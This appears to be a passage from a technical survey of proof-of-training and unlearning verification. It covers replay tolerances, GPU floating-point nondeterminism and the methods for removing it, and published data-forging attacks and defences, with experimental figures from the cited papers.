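The test for skipped data gives an upper limit on how much is missing. The verifier measures how much each record's score rises over a segment and sets a cutoff that 10% of held-out records fall below. Records used in training should rarely fall below it, but about 10% of skipped records should, because the model didn't train on them either. If the developer skipped half of the listed records, at least 5% of the list should fall below the cutoff. If only 2% does, the developer skipped at most 20%. In the experiments, this estimate separated honest segments from ones with 5%, 50% or 95% of the data missing. A high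 estimate doesn't prove that data is missing, so the verifier would then replay the segment.

Extra data is harder to detect because the verifier can't look for traces of text it doesn't know about. The team added either 50% more of the same kind of text or 5% of computer code to a single segment. The memorization test didn't detect either addition, but both made the weights change by a suspicious amount. A segment in this run contained about 490 million tokens (words or parts of words), so the smaller addition was roughly 25 million tokens. A much smaller one might not stand out, which would leave the verifier no reason to replay that segment. A developer could also skip some listed data to make room for the extra data, which Choi and colleagues say would hide the change in size.

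A verifier checking an unlearning claim may know which records are in the forget set, so it could look in every checkpoint for signs of recent training on them. Choi and colleagues did not test this, and it might not work for a small forget set. Their 1% samples contained about five million tokens per segment, while a person's records might fill a few pages.

For altered training data, they rely on an argument instead of an experiment. To craft data that produces a particular update, a forger needs to know what the model's weights will be when it trains on that data. Their rule for deriving the random seed from the dataset prevents this, because altering the data changes the seed and therefore the weights. They know of no way to craft data that would work regardless of the weights. The rule can't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because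 the data doesn't exist when training starts.

### Training code with a hidden target

Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, argue that researchers keep breaking these schemes because their security rests on intuition. They formally define what a forger can do and assume two limits. First, the forger cannot find a way to train the stolen model with less computation unless the training program uses that model's weights. Second, the forger cannot find data that produces a chosen update with less computation than an ordinary training step, unless the program gives the same result for any data. A forger who wants to save computation therefore has to manipulate either the training program or the data.

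One of their attacks passes replay even with a well-chosen tolerance. The forger submits a program that trains on real data while also pulling the weights towards the stolen model. Every segment replays correctly because the program did produce it. Jia and colleagues had dismissed this kind of attack because the stolen weights would appear in the submitted training method. Chang and colleagues reply that a developer may submit a program the verifier can run but not easily read, and that rebuilding every program from a description would be too much work. A verifier interested in training data still has a strong reason to insist on readable code, because weights hidden in a program could carry the influence of unlisted data.

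Their own remedy uses the fact that forged checkpoints depend less on the training data than honest ones do. They prove this, under their two assumptions, in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Mutual information is impractical to calculate for a large network, so the verifier instead uses the submitted checkpoints and program to construct a small set of artificial images that would produce a similar series of checkpoints if used for training. It then trains new models on those images and tests them on real ones. The honest transcript should yield the most useful images and therefore the most accurate models.

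The team tested this with three networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, comparing the honest transcript with seven forgeries. With the largest artificial sets, of 500 images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for CIFAR-100, new models from the honest transcript were 1.07 to 1.41 times as accurate as those from the best forgery. With 100 images on CIFAR-10, at least one forgery gave more accurate models than the honest transcript on each of the three networks.

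The method chooses among competing transcripts, which suits a dispute over who owns a model, but a regulator usually has only one transcript. The analysis also excludes forgers willing to use more compute than honest training requires. And a set of 1,000 artificial images is unlikely to reveal whether a few particular records were among the 50,000 used.

Chang and colleagues also defeated an earlier scheme that checked six statistics of the checkpoints instead of replaying training. When they saved a checkpoint every five epochs, five of the statistics were the same for an honest and a forged run, and the sixth favoured the forgery. *PoLO* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces replay with watermarks, hidden patterns in the weights. At each stage of training, the developer adds a watermark computed from a hash of the previous stage. Checking the watermarks takes 1.5% to 10% of the resources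 needed for conventional replay, and forging them takes 1.1 to 4 times the resources needed for an honest proof. The verifier never sees the data, so the watermarks can't show which data the developer used.

### Whether the final weights make a valid transcript cheap

A more serious attack would be a transcript that takes little compute to make and consists entirely of ordinary training steps, from random weights to a model that someone else trained. It would pass even if the verifier replayed everything and allowed no error. Fang and colleagues tried to make one and failed.

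They first tested whether a forger could steer a new model towards the stolen one by choosing the order of the training images. For each image in the training set, they calculated whether a step on that image alone would bring the two models closer. None did, whether the new model was untrained or had already trained for 200 epochs. They then generated artificial training data, but the model tended to move away from the stolen one as it got better at its task, and towards it as it got worse. Finally, they tried an update rule designed to approach the stolen weights, although the original scheme would not permit it. The model got steadily closer to those weights but was still far from them after as much computation as honest training takes.

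They believe that no low-compute method currently exists for deep networks but could not prove it. They worked out some statistical properties that such a method would need, but whether any method can have them is an open question. The answer depends on how training reaches one of a network's many good solutions, which theorists do not yet understand well. For simpler models with a single best solution, anyone who trains to the end gets the same weights, so a valid transcript can't show who trained the model first.

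In unlearning, the developer already has the data and the original transcript. In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) retrained small image models on the retain set alone, but chose records that would imitate the effect of the forget set. These were real training steps, so they replayed with zero error. The imitation achieved little in the ordinary setting. On CIFAR-10, the original model scored 100 on the forget set, the honestly retrained one 83.6, and the dishonest one at most 83.8. A version that took less computation adapted the original transcript without retraining. It kept the score at 100, but passed only if the check allowed an error of about 0.001. A developer might also keep the original checkpoints and claim that other data produced them. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that the model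 would then appear both to have trained on certain records and not to have trained on them.

Given these experiments, a verifier cannot rely on fixed tolerances, predictable choices of segments or unread training code. It could instead scale the tolerance, draw segments at random after the commitment and read the code. The random draw could still miss small additions of data, and neither Fang and colleagues nor Choi and colleagues tested this combination against a forger who knew about it. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently prove replay secure, but they found no attack that would defeat an exact replay of every step.

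## Measurements of GPU nondeterminism and three ways to deal with it

Exact replay is difficult because most training uses graphics processing units (GPUs). These chips do thousands of calculations at once and can give slightly different results when the same training is run twice, even when no one cheats. Researchers have tried tolerating the difference, recording or preventing it, and reproducing a GPU's exact arithmetic on another machine.

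### Why an honest replay differs

Computers store weights as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. The FP16 format uses 16 bits per number. Its largest value is 65,504, and near that limit neighbouring values are 32 apart.

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how the order of addition can change an FP16 sum, using 65504, −65504 and 1. Adding the first two gives 0, and adding 1 then gives 1. Adding −65504 and 1 first should give −65503, but FP16 cannot represent that number, so it rounds to −65504. Adding 65504 then gives 0.

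This matters because training consists largely of matrix multiplications, and each number in the resulting matrix is a sum of many products, often thousands. A GPU splits the sum among many small processors and combines their partial sums, so a different split can give a different result.

Much of the variation comes from software. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, and each operation usually has several kernels. According to *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026), training software picks one based on the size of the matrices, the hardware and sometimes timing measurements, and different kernels add in different orders. Some kernels add each partial sum as soon as it is ready, so the order can change even between runs on the same machine. When a model is spread over several GPUs, a communication library combines their partial sums in an order that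 depends on the message size, the number of GPUs and the network.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a finding by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that trained models answer identical prompts differently mainly because kernels add numbers in an order that depends on how many requests they process together.

Even with the same software, different types of GPU can produce different results. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, fixed the software version and random seed and switched on the deterministic options. Repeated runs on one type of GPU then gave identical models, but runs on three types gave three different models. Across five types of GPU, the same seed produced identical lists of random numbers only up to a length of 40,960.

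Chips can also round differently even when they add in the same order. Badash and colleagues compute (65504 × 1) + (1 × 0.001) + (−65504 × 1) + (1 × 0.001), which equals 0.002. An NVIDIA L40S gives 0 and an NVIDIA A100 gives 0.0020.

They present this as a difference between chips, but they later find that the two chip designs add products in the same way. Under the rules they worked out, 0.001 disappears whenever the chip adds it in the same group as 65504. The A100 could reach 0.0020 only by adding the small products separately from the large ones, so the way the software arranged the numbers may have contributed to the difference.

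Honest runs on different GPUs can produce models with similar weights. Srivastava and colleagues measured an average distance of 1.1 between the weights of such models, compared with 133 for runs that read the data in different orders. Jia and colleagues had found much larger differences when they repeated a whole run, so the size of the differences depends heavily on the setup.

GPU nondeterminism also grows as developers move to shorter number formats to save money. Rhyner and colleagues split a language model with 8 billion parameters over four GPUs instead of two and counted how many of its predicted tokens changed. The count was 18 times as high in a 4-bit format as in BF16, a 16-bit format common in training.

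### Tolerating the difference

*OVIG* keeps a tolerance but applies it to gradients instead of weights. The total distance between two sets of weights can hide a change concentrated in a few of them, so the verifier examines how the differences are distributed.

To set the tolerance, someone trains honestly for a short time and replays the segments on several types of GPU. Each replay gives a second version of the segment's final weights. The program computes the gradient at both versions on the same minibatch, subtracts one gradient from the other, and keeps the largest difference that any GPU produced for each weight. It then records the size of these differences at 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th, and multiplies each by three as a safety margin. A segment passes if its differences stay within these limits at every percentile, both in absolute terms and relative to the size of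 the gradient.

The experiments used ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD, and four models that handled text or images. With a boundary calibrated on the first 100 steps and no safety margin, the check wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of the next 3,000 honest steps. Other tests reused boundaries, with the margin, after changing the dataset, the input length, the GPU or the part of the model being trained. The highest rate of wrong rejections was 1.1%, when a boundary from a mathematics dataset was used on general instructions.

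These rates are per check, so at 1.1% a verifier who checks 25 segments would reject 24% of honest runs.

In the attack tests, the developer skipped a tenth of a minibatch, reused an old gradient, secretly computed in lower precision, or altered the input (by a single token for the language models). The check caught every case. Average gradient differences ranged from about 700 to over two million times the boundary.

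In a harder test, the developer knew the boundary and stayed inside it, adding at each step the largest push towards a chosen wrong answer that the check would allow. The attack targeted the 100 examples on which the model was least sure of its correct answer. It changed none of these answers when it stayed within the boundary. Without a check, it changed 86% of them on the language model Qwen3-4B and all of them on two other models.

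The attack lasted only 100 steps, though. On Qwen3-4B, the typical push closed about 0.0014% of the gap between the right and wrong answers. If the effect grew linearly with the number of steps, a million steps would close 14% of the typical gap, which might be enough to change some answers.

A tolerance on weight distance did worse against the same attack, especially with long segments. On Qwen3-4B, the attack never succeeded when the verifier compared weights after every step, but always succeeded when the verifier compared them every 2,000 steps. With the gradient boundary, the attack failed at every segment length tested.

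Longer segments also account for the savings in storage. Storing evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduced its size from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes, a factor of 1,996. Checking 5% of these segments added 14.3% to the computation, not counting calibration.

Both figures come from a modelled run of a million steps that trained only 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's roughly 4 billion parameters, using a basic optimizer with no stored state. Adam, a common optimizer, stores two extra numbers per weight, which would roughly triple the size of each checkpoint.

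*OVIG* does not claim to catch attacks on the optimizer state or deviations that do not show in the gradients of the weights being trained, such as listing "D, D" instead of G and B in the one-weight example. The scheme also assumes that most members of the verifying committee are honest, and it gives them access to the data they need for replay.

### Recording how the developer rounded

Srivastava and colleagues remove the need for a tolerance by making the verifier's results match the developer's exactly. Both parties compute in 64-bit floating point (FP64) and round to 32-bit (FP32) after each layer. Differences between GPUs start in the last digits, so rounding removes most of them.

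Rounding fails to make two results match when they fall on either side of a halfway point. For example, when rounding to whole numbers, the developer's GPU might compute 2.4999, which rounds to 2, while the verifier's computes 2.5001, which rounds to 3. The developer therefore logs that it rounded down, and the verifier rounds down too.

When a result is already close to the number it rounds to, the developer logs "ignore" instead of a direction, so that the verifier doesn't copy the rounding decision. For example, if the developer computes 2.9999 and rounds up to 3, while the verifier computes 3.0001, copying "up" would give 4.

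The verifier then repeats the entire training run. Both sides build a Merkle tree from the hashes of their checkpoints and compare roots. If the roots differ, they compare the hashes one level down, follow the first branch that differs, and repeat until they reach the first checkpoint where they disagree. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes ten rounds. A judge can re-run only the steps just before that checkpoint, and this check also protects an honest developer from a false accusation.

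The team trained ResNet-50, which has 23 million parameters, and fine-tuned GPT-2. The developer and verifier got identical weights with every pairing of three GPU types (A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti). Training took the developer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the verifier 1.3 to 1.7 times as long, as running the same program without rounding or logging. The paper lists the extra time for higher-precision training as a limitation.

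After compression, the logs took 91 to 96 megabytes per step for ResNet-50 and 18 to 20 megabytes for GPT-2. At that rate, the 100 epochs of ResNet-50 training would produce about 7 terabytes. Almost all of this data would go unused, since the verifier needed only 20 to 25 corrections per step, but nobody knows in advance which ones it will need.

A dishonest developer could use the log to steer the result. When the verifier's value is near a halfway point, the verifier can't tell whether the logged rounding direction is honest, and *n* such choices allow up to 2ⁿ different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that a developer could not plant a chosen backdoor this way, because all of these models come from the agreed data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

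They assume that the verifier copies a logged rounding direction only when its own value is near a halfway point, but their procedure does not check this. A developer could log "up" where both machines computed 2.2, and the verifier would round to 3. To prevent this, the verifier should reject any logged direction that its own result clearly contradicts.

### Fixing the order of addition

Developers can also prevent the differences by using kernels that always add in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) does this with a library called RepOps, which computes each entry of a matrix product by adding its terms one after another in a fixed order. The GPU can still compute many entries at once because they do not depend on each other.

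This made training a language model with about a billion parameters take 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on the older T4. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on an A100 took 126% longer. The library supported only FP32 and a single GPU per run.

*Verde* uses this library to settle disputes between providers. A client pays at least two providers for the same training run and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee finds the first step at which their hashes differ. For this search, the providers repeat part of the run and save checkpoints at shorter intervals. With 20 checkpoints at each level of the search, they repeat less than 6% of the training.

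Each provider then gives the referee hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in the disputed step. The referee re-runs only the first operation on which the providers disagree, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The result is guaranteed to be correct if at least one provider is honest. If all of them submit the same false result, the client accepts it because there is no dispute.

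The same company, Gensyn, has since extended the library to many GPUs. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters on 48 GPUs. Anyone can replay any of its training steps on a single machine and get exactly the same bits, whether it uses an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple GPU or a CPU.

Fixing the order was not enough, because some chips multiply and add in one operation that rounds once, while others round twice. Apple GPUs also treat extremely small numbers as zero, so the team made all the other chips do the same. They also replaced the random number generators and fixed the order of the data and of communication between GPUs. Training was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with standard software.

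A fixed order adds much less overhead if the result only has to repeat on the same equipment. Rhyner and colleagues cite an overhead of 2% for the deterministic mode of Megatron Core, NVIDIA's software for training large models. Individual operations can slow down more. *DASH* (2026) reports that determinism lowers the throughput of attention, the part of a language model that relates words to each other, by up to 37.9%, and recovers some of this with better scheduling.

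Developers already train large models deterministically. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a large language model from China, as deterministic from end to end. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) used deterministic BF16 arithmetic to reproduce 2,100 fine-tuning steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

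Fixing the order of addition may not be enough to get identical results across vendors, because their chips round low-precision products differently. Rhyner and colleagues make the sums exact, so that neither order nor intermediate rounding can affect them. In the 4-bit format they studied, the numbers have so few digits that a GPU's normal 32-bit running total is usually exact. Their program checks whether this is guaranteed for a given result and uses a slower exact method where it is not. A model with 8 billion parameters stayed identical on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs over 200 training steps. In tests of three models with larger inputs on AMD GPUs, the method added 11.8% to 60.5% to the time per step.

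### Emulating the GPU on another machine

Badash and colleagues keep the developer's kernels unchanged and have the verifier imitate the GPU. They focus on the Tensor Core, the part of an NVIDIA GPU that multiplies small blocks of matrices. NVIDIA does not fully document the Tensor Core's arithmetic, so they worked it out by feeding the core carefully chosen numbers.

One test adds 1, −1 and a tiny number. The first two cancel, so the answer should be the tiny number, but that number disappears if the chip keeps too few digits while adding. The team measured how many digits the chip keeps by making the number smaller until it vanished. To find the order of addition, they gave some products huge values that cancel each other. If the total came out as though those products were zero, the chip must have added them as a group.

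Ampere GPUs, such as the A100, add the first eight of sixteen products to the running total, then the other eight. The newer Hopper GPUs add all sixteen at once and keep one more binary digit. Both drop extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

The team built these rules into a CPU program that covers three GPU architectures (Ampere, Hopper and Lovelace) and three number formats (FP16, BF16 and FP8). Its results matched the GPUs' results bit for bit on 100,000 random products of 16 by 16 matrices, and on products of 4096 by 4096 matrices.

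Emulating one of these larger products took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro. An H100 would take about 0.14 milliseconds to do the same 137 billion or so arithmetic operations at the peak speed Donaghy and colleagues assume, so the emulation is roughly 350,000 times slower than the GPU's peak. The matrix products in one training step the size of *OPEN-1B*'s would take about four months on that CPU, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Badash and colleagues reply that a verifier only needs to reproduce a computation once, and they expect a GPU version to be faster.

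The emulator cannot yet run a whole model. It does not support attention, convolutions (a standard operation in image networks), chips from other vendors, or training spread over several GPUs. To replay multi-GPU training, the verifier would also have to reproduce the order in which the GPUs combined their results.

The verifier must also know how the developer's kernel divided each large matrix into blocks. The team tested against kernels it had written. Arun and colleagues note that NVIDIA's widely used kernel library, cuDNN, is closed source, so a verifier may be unable to look up how its kernels divide matrices.

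### Changes, equipment and room to cheat

| Method | What the developer must change | What the verifier must own | Room left for a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OVIG* | Save and commit to evidence at the end of each segment | GPUs that can train the model, and a calibrated boundary | Changes within the boundary or invisible in the gradients |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Train in higher precision and log rounding decisions | Enough GPUs to repeat the whole run | Choice of direction near halfway points |
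| Arun and colleagues | Replace the kernels with fixed-order ones | Enough to re-run one operation, if another provider repeats the run | None in the arithmetic, if one provider is honest |
| Badash and colleagues | Nothing, but disclose the GPU type | A CPU and a great deal of time | None in matrix products, but other operations need a separate check |

If the verifier can demand an exact match, a step fails when even one bit of the weights differs. The verifier would then detect even a single record left off the list if it replayed the step that used that record, unless other data gave exactly the same update. Srivastava and colleagues and Arun and colleagues have a second party repeat the whole run, so nobody has to choose which segments to check. Donaghy and colleagues hope that many volunteers will cover the run by checking separate steps.

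*OVIG* checks only a sample of segments (5% in its cost figures), so it would usually miss a single false one. It relies on a deposit that the developer loses if caught. The deposit must be large enough to outweigh the benefit of cheating, which is hard to estimate when the developer wants to hide what data it used.

A regulator that can rent the same GPUs as the developer can probably get an exact match most cheaply with an ordinary deterministic mode, without logs or emulation. Rhyner and colleagues cite an overhead of 2% for this, but the match holds only if the verifier also splits the model across its GPUs in the same way. Replaying a single training step of a model trained on thousands of GPUs could therefore require renting thousands of them.

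## Whether the same checkpoints can be explained by different data

Even an exact replay can't distinguish the listed minibatches from others that give the same update. A developer may therefore be able to keep every checkpoint but replace the forget set in the transcript with other data. This is called data forging, and it would undermine claim 2, that the listed data drove the training, and claim 4, that the forget set is absent from the chain. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can do it well enough to pass a careful check.

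### Why an average does not identify a minibatch

In the one-weight model, any two minibatches with the same average give the same update. Suppose someone asks the developer to remove record F, which is 5. F appears twice in the transcript, with E (3) in segment 1, where the minibatch averages 4, and with B (4) in segment 3, where it averages 4.5. The developer can replace the first minibatch with A and C (2 and 6) and the second with E and C (3 and 6). Every replay still matches exactly, and F no longer appears in the transcript, even though the developer hasn't retrained the model.

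The same trick fails for record G, whose value is 12. In segment 4, the minibatch of G and D averages 10. No other record exceeds 8, so no minibatch without G can average 10.

A real network's gradient has one entry per weight, and a forged minibatch has to match all of them. LeNet5, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, has 61,706 weights. The attack also depends on averaging gradients across a minibatch, because a single record's gradient usually identifies that record. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues offer a proof that two different examples never give the same gradient in a fully connected network, where every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. The proof has a gap for examples that activate none of the first layer's units, but otherwise it holds. It does not extend to minibatches of two or more examples.

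### Forgeability and the existence proof

Thudi and colleagues made this idea precise. A dataset D′ forges a dataset D if, for every exact transcript that D could produce from given starting weights, someone can replace the minibatches with minibatches from D′, leave the checkpoints unchanged, and keep the replay error of every step within a tolerance ε. In unlearning, D′ is D without the forget set, so the developer needs to change only the steps that used the forget set.

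Their existence proof relies on large minibatches having similar averages. Let σ² be the variance of a single record's gradient, added up over all the weights, and let b be the number of records in a minibatch, drawn independently. Chebyshev's inequality then gives

probability that the minibatch gradient is at least ε from the overall mean ≤ σ²/(bε²)

Two minibatches that are both within ε of the mean are within 2ε of each other. The eight toy records have a variance of 9, so for ε = 0.1 the bound is 900/b. For minibatches of two, the bound is 450, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. With 90,000 records per minibatch, at most 1% of minibatches are 0.1 or more from the mean, so nearly any two will match to within 0.2, whichever records they contain.

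The theorem assumes that the developer can choose the minibatch size b freely and can keep drawing new records from the same source forever. Even then, it shows only that, for any tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is part of some larger dataset that can be forged by one sharing no records with it, which doesn't guarantee that a given dataset can itself be forged. A developer who has already trained with 1,000 records per minibatch can't change that number afterwards. When minibatches are large enough for the theorem to apply, no single record affects any step much, and Thudi and colleagues note that such a run probably leaks less about its data.

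They also tested forging with LeNet5 on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits. For each step that had used the record to be deleted, their program drew random minibatches from the other images and kept the one whose update came closest to the recorded update. With 1,000 images per minibatch, the error was around 10⁻⁶ in all 100 trials. Smaller minibatches gave much larger errors, and swapping individual images afterwards helped only a little. When the program could use only 1,000 of the 60,000 images, the error still stayed below 10⁻⁴, so a developer might even claim to have unlearned most of the dataset.

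Forging can take a lot of computation, because each altered step requires one gradient computation per candidate minibatch. With 1,000 images per minibatch, a pass through MNIST takes only 60 steps, so a forger who tries more than 60 candidates per altered step does more work than honest retraining would take. On a larger dataset with the same minibatch size, retraining takes more steps per pass, but a single record still occurs in only one of them.

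Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither the final weights nor the checkpoints can prove unlearning. If the retain set could have produced the same weights, a developer can meet any definition based on weights by doing nothing. Definitions that compare probability distributions also fail if the developer controls the sampling, since it can pick minibatches that reproduce the original distribution. They argue that outsiders can audit only whether the developer ran a particular algorithm designed to be audited.

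This is a strong argument against the definitions, because a single counterexample breaks a definition. A verifier only needs to know whether a developer can forge the particular transcript being examined. Thudi and colleagues call their experiments initial results and say that the attack might not pass every replay check.

### Denying that a record was used

In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) use forging to dispute membership inference attacks, which examine a model and predict whether a given record was in its training data. If an attack correctly identifies someone's record as training data, the developer can answer with a forged transcript that reaches the same model, within a small error, without that record. Kong and colleagues call this a proof of repudiation.

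A developer who wants to be ready for any accusation needs such a transcript for every record in the dataset. Repeating the original attack for each record would take far too long, but reusing forged minibatches across many records made the process about a thousand times more efficient. The method was also extended to training that randomly flips images. The reported results include valid repudiations for at least 98.8% of MNIST records and 87.8% of CIFAR-10 records. The repudiations worked against five membership inference attacks, including some of the strongest.

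They failed for outliers, and Kong and colleagues prove that this failure is unavoidable for linear models. Record G in the toy run shows why, since no other records in the dataset can replace it.

A repudiation shows only that the developer could have reached the model without training on the record. That may be enough to cast doubt on an accusation, and Kong and colleagues argue that nobody can "go to court" with the output of a membership inference attack alone. But a developer that claims to have unlearned data has the burden of proof itself, and the transcript doesn't establish the claim if the same checkpoints could have been produced with or without that data.

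### Exact replay and unforgeable steps

The forgeries so far all leave some error, and they pass only if the verifier attributes it to hardware. Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that an honest replay with the original software, hardware and seeds has no error, so any difference points to cheating. They also give conditions that a verifier can check on an actual checkpoint. If these are met, they prove that no other selection of the data gives the same gradient at that step.

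The test, from Baluta's thesis, *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), uses the least significant bit, the last binary digit of each number in a gradient. It writes the gradients as whole numbers and collects their last bits in a table of zeros and ones. If two different minibatches had the same total, the last bits of the records that appear in only one of them would have to cancel out. This can't happen when the table has full rank, which means that no set of records has last bits that cancel in this way. The toy model can't pass this test because it has eight records and only one weight.

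At a precision of 26 bits, the test proved that all 55 checkpoints in the experiments were unforgeable. Of these, 25 came from LeNet5, 25 from a small ResNet and 5 from a small VGG, another image network. The same checkpoints had counted as forgeable by the methods of the earlier work. Baluta and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the definitions of forgeability, since the earlier one allowed a small error and theirs allows none.

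Small errors matter because training amplifies them. In the thesis, differences of 10⁻¹⁴, caused only by the order of addition, made models diverge within five epochs. A verifier who replayed a forged transcript continuously, instead of restarting at each checkpoint, would therefore end up with a different model. But hardware noise has the same effect on an honest run, so continuous replay exposes a forgery only when the arithmetic is exact.

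Baluta has presented the test as a way to settle lawsuits in which artists accuse AI companies of training on their work. That would require the company to hand over its checkpoints and data. The result would also hold only for the data tested. If the company can make up new records, the proof no longer applies.

### How large forging errors are beside honest ones

Requiring zero error is practical only when the verifier can reproduce the developer's arithmetic exactly. Suliman and colleagues therefore asked whether errors from forging could pass for ordinary hardware noise. They trained four small models, replayed each step ten times and recorded the largest error from these honest replays. The models were LeNet5, a small VGG, a fully connected network for census data and a transformer (the design behind most language models) that classified film reviews. The table gives the largest errors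 for three of them.

| Model | FP32 | FP16 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5 | about 10⁻⁸ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Small VGG | below 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Census network | below 10⁻⁶ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

The FP32 figure for LeNet5 is for minibatches of 100. The 16-bit columns are for mixed-precision training, which does part of the arithmetic in the 16-bit format.

They then ran the published attacks on the same transcripts. When the forger had to replace a whole minibatch, the errors were at least 10,000 times the honest ones in FP32 and FP16, and about 100 times in BF16. For LeNet5, that means errors of at least about 10⁻⁴. This is a hundred times what Thudi and colleagues reported for the same network with large minibatches, so the two teams' setups or measurements probably differed.

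Replacing one record is easier, because the rest of the minibatch stays the same. In BF16, with minibatches of 100, the forging error was sometimes no larger than the honest error and sometimes ten times as large. In other settings it ranged from ten to nearly 100,000 times the honest error. The error was largest when the model did badly on the record being replaced, as it often does early in training. Such a record has a large gradient that few other records can match. Kong and colleagues' outliers also fit the pattern that the records that affect a model most are the hardest to forge.

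A developer deleting a record must also forge every step that used it, typically one per epoch. Finding a good match for a late step isn't enough if the verifier might replay the step from the first epoch.

Suliman and colleagues conclude that existing attacks can't fool an informed verifier, but they admit that choosing the tolerance is hard. A verifier who replays LeNet5 on a single type of GPU sees errors of 10⁻⁸ and might set the tolerance there. An honest developer who used a different GPU could then fail, since errors between the two GPU types in the study reached 10⁻⁶. Raising the tolerance to allow for this also lets a forger's errors be a hundred times larger.

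### Solving for data that match exactly

The published attacks search among existing records. Suliman and colleagues also asked whether a forger could calculate new records that give exactly the same gradient. This is easy in the toy model, where changing G and B from 12 and 4 to 11 and 5 leaves their average at 8.

For a fully connected network, the changes to the inputs have to meet two conditions. They must cancel out when the program multiplies the inputs by the error signals to get the first layer's gradient. They must also be invisible to the first layer, so that each of its units receives the same total as before. Every later layer then computes exactly what it did originally, and the whole gradient stays the same. Both conditions are systems of linear equations. If d is the number of values in an input, b the size of the minibatch and h the number of units in the first layer, there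 are infinitely many solutions whenever

d × b > h × (d + b)

Suliman and colleagues forged a minibatch of 32 MNIST images, each with 784 pixels, for a network with eight units in its first layer. They solved 6,528 equations in 25,088 unknown pixel values. The forged minibatch's gradient matched the original to about 10⁻⁷, which is in the range of hardware noise.

But the forged inputs weren't valid images. A pixel must be a whole number from 0 to 255, and the solutions can contain fractions, negative numbers or values that are too large. Any verifier who looks at the data would reject them. Some of the infinitely many solutions may consist entirely of valid images, but nobody has an efficient way to find them. Suliman and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that the search may be computationally infeasible even for simple linear models. However, a developer with an unusual kind of data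 might face looser limits on what counts as valid.

*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) takes a more general approach, measuring how much of the space of possible records would forge a given gradient to within ε. Under mild assumptions, this volume shrinks at least as fast as ε raised to the power (d − r)/2, where d is again the number of values in a record and r depends on how the gradient varies with the data. For linear regression, r is at most 2, so with 100 values per record, tightening the tolerance tenfold would shrink the bound by a factor of 10⁴⁹.

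Thudi and colleagues found that random sampling works when the tolerance is fixed and the minibatch grows. The result from Dixit and colleagues is compatible with this because it applies when the minibatch size is fixed and the tolerance tightens. A verifier who wants to make forging difficult should therefore limit the minibatch size as well as the tolerance.

Dixit and colleagues infer that a forger must use strange-looking data, which statistical tests could detect. Their inference doesn't apply to a forger who accepts a looser match and picks from genuine records, as in most published attacks.

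### A loose tolerance and a free choice of minibatches

In their 2024 experiments on unlearning, Zhang and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion than Suliman and colleagues did. One of their two methods edits the original transcript, and the other retrains the model on minibatches chosen to imitate the forget set.

They edited the checkpoints as well as the data because a verifier would notice receiving the same checkpoints after every deletion request. Wherever a minibatch contained a forgotten record, they replaced that record with the most similar one of the same class and recomputed the next checkpoint. They changed all the other checkpoints slightly, using one tiny training step on a random retained record. With 2% of the data in the forget set, the replay error was below 0.001 for most steps.

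Whether this passes depends on the tolerance. Zhang and colleagues considered 0.001 small compared with the size of the networks, but it is at least a thousand times the honest FP32 errors that Suliman and colleagues measured. In BF16, though, the small VGG's honest error reached 0.0006, so a verifier would need a tolerance close to 0.001. The comparison is rough because the networks and settings differed, but it suggests that the attack is a real concern for models trained in BF16 unless the verifier can get an exact match.

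The retraining method leaves no error to detect at any tolerance. Claims 1 to 4 are all literally true of its transcript, but information about the forget set can still reach the model through the choice of minibatches.

Almost none of the forget set's influence got through on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the original model scored 99.5 on the forget set, the honestly retrained one 96.4, and the dishonestly retrained one 98.2, although the two retrained models did equally well on new images. The choice of minibatches had therefore preserved more than half of the difference between the original model and the honestly retrained one. This method compares gradients at every step. A faster version, which simply uses the most similar images, preserved nothing. Neither version saves any computation compared with honest retraining.

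### Fixing the order in advance

All of these attacks assume that the developer chooses which records go into each minibatch after seeing the forget set's effect. A developer who has to commit to the data and their order before training starts cannot do this.

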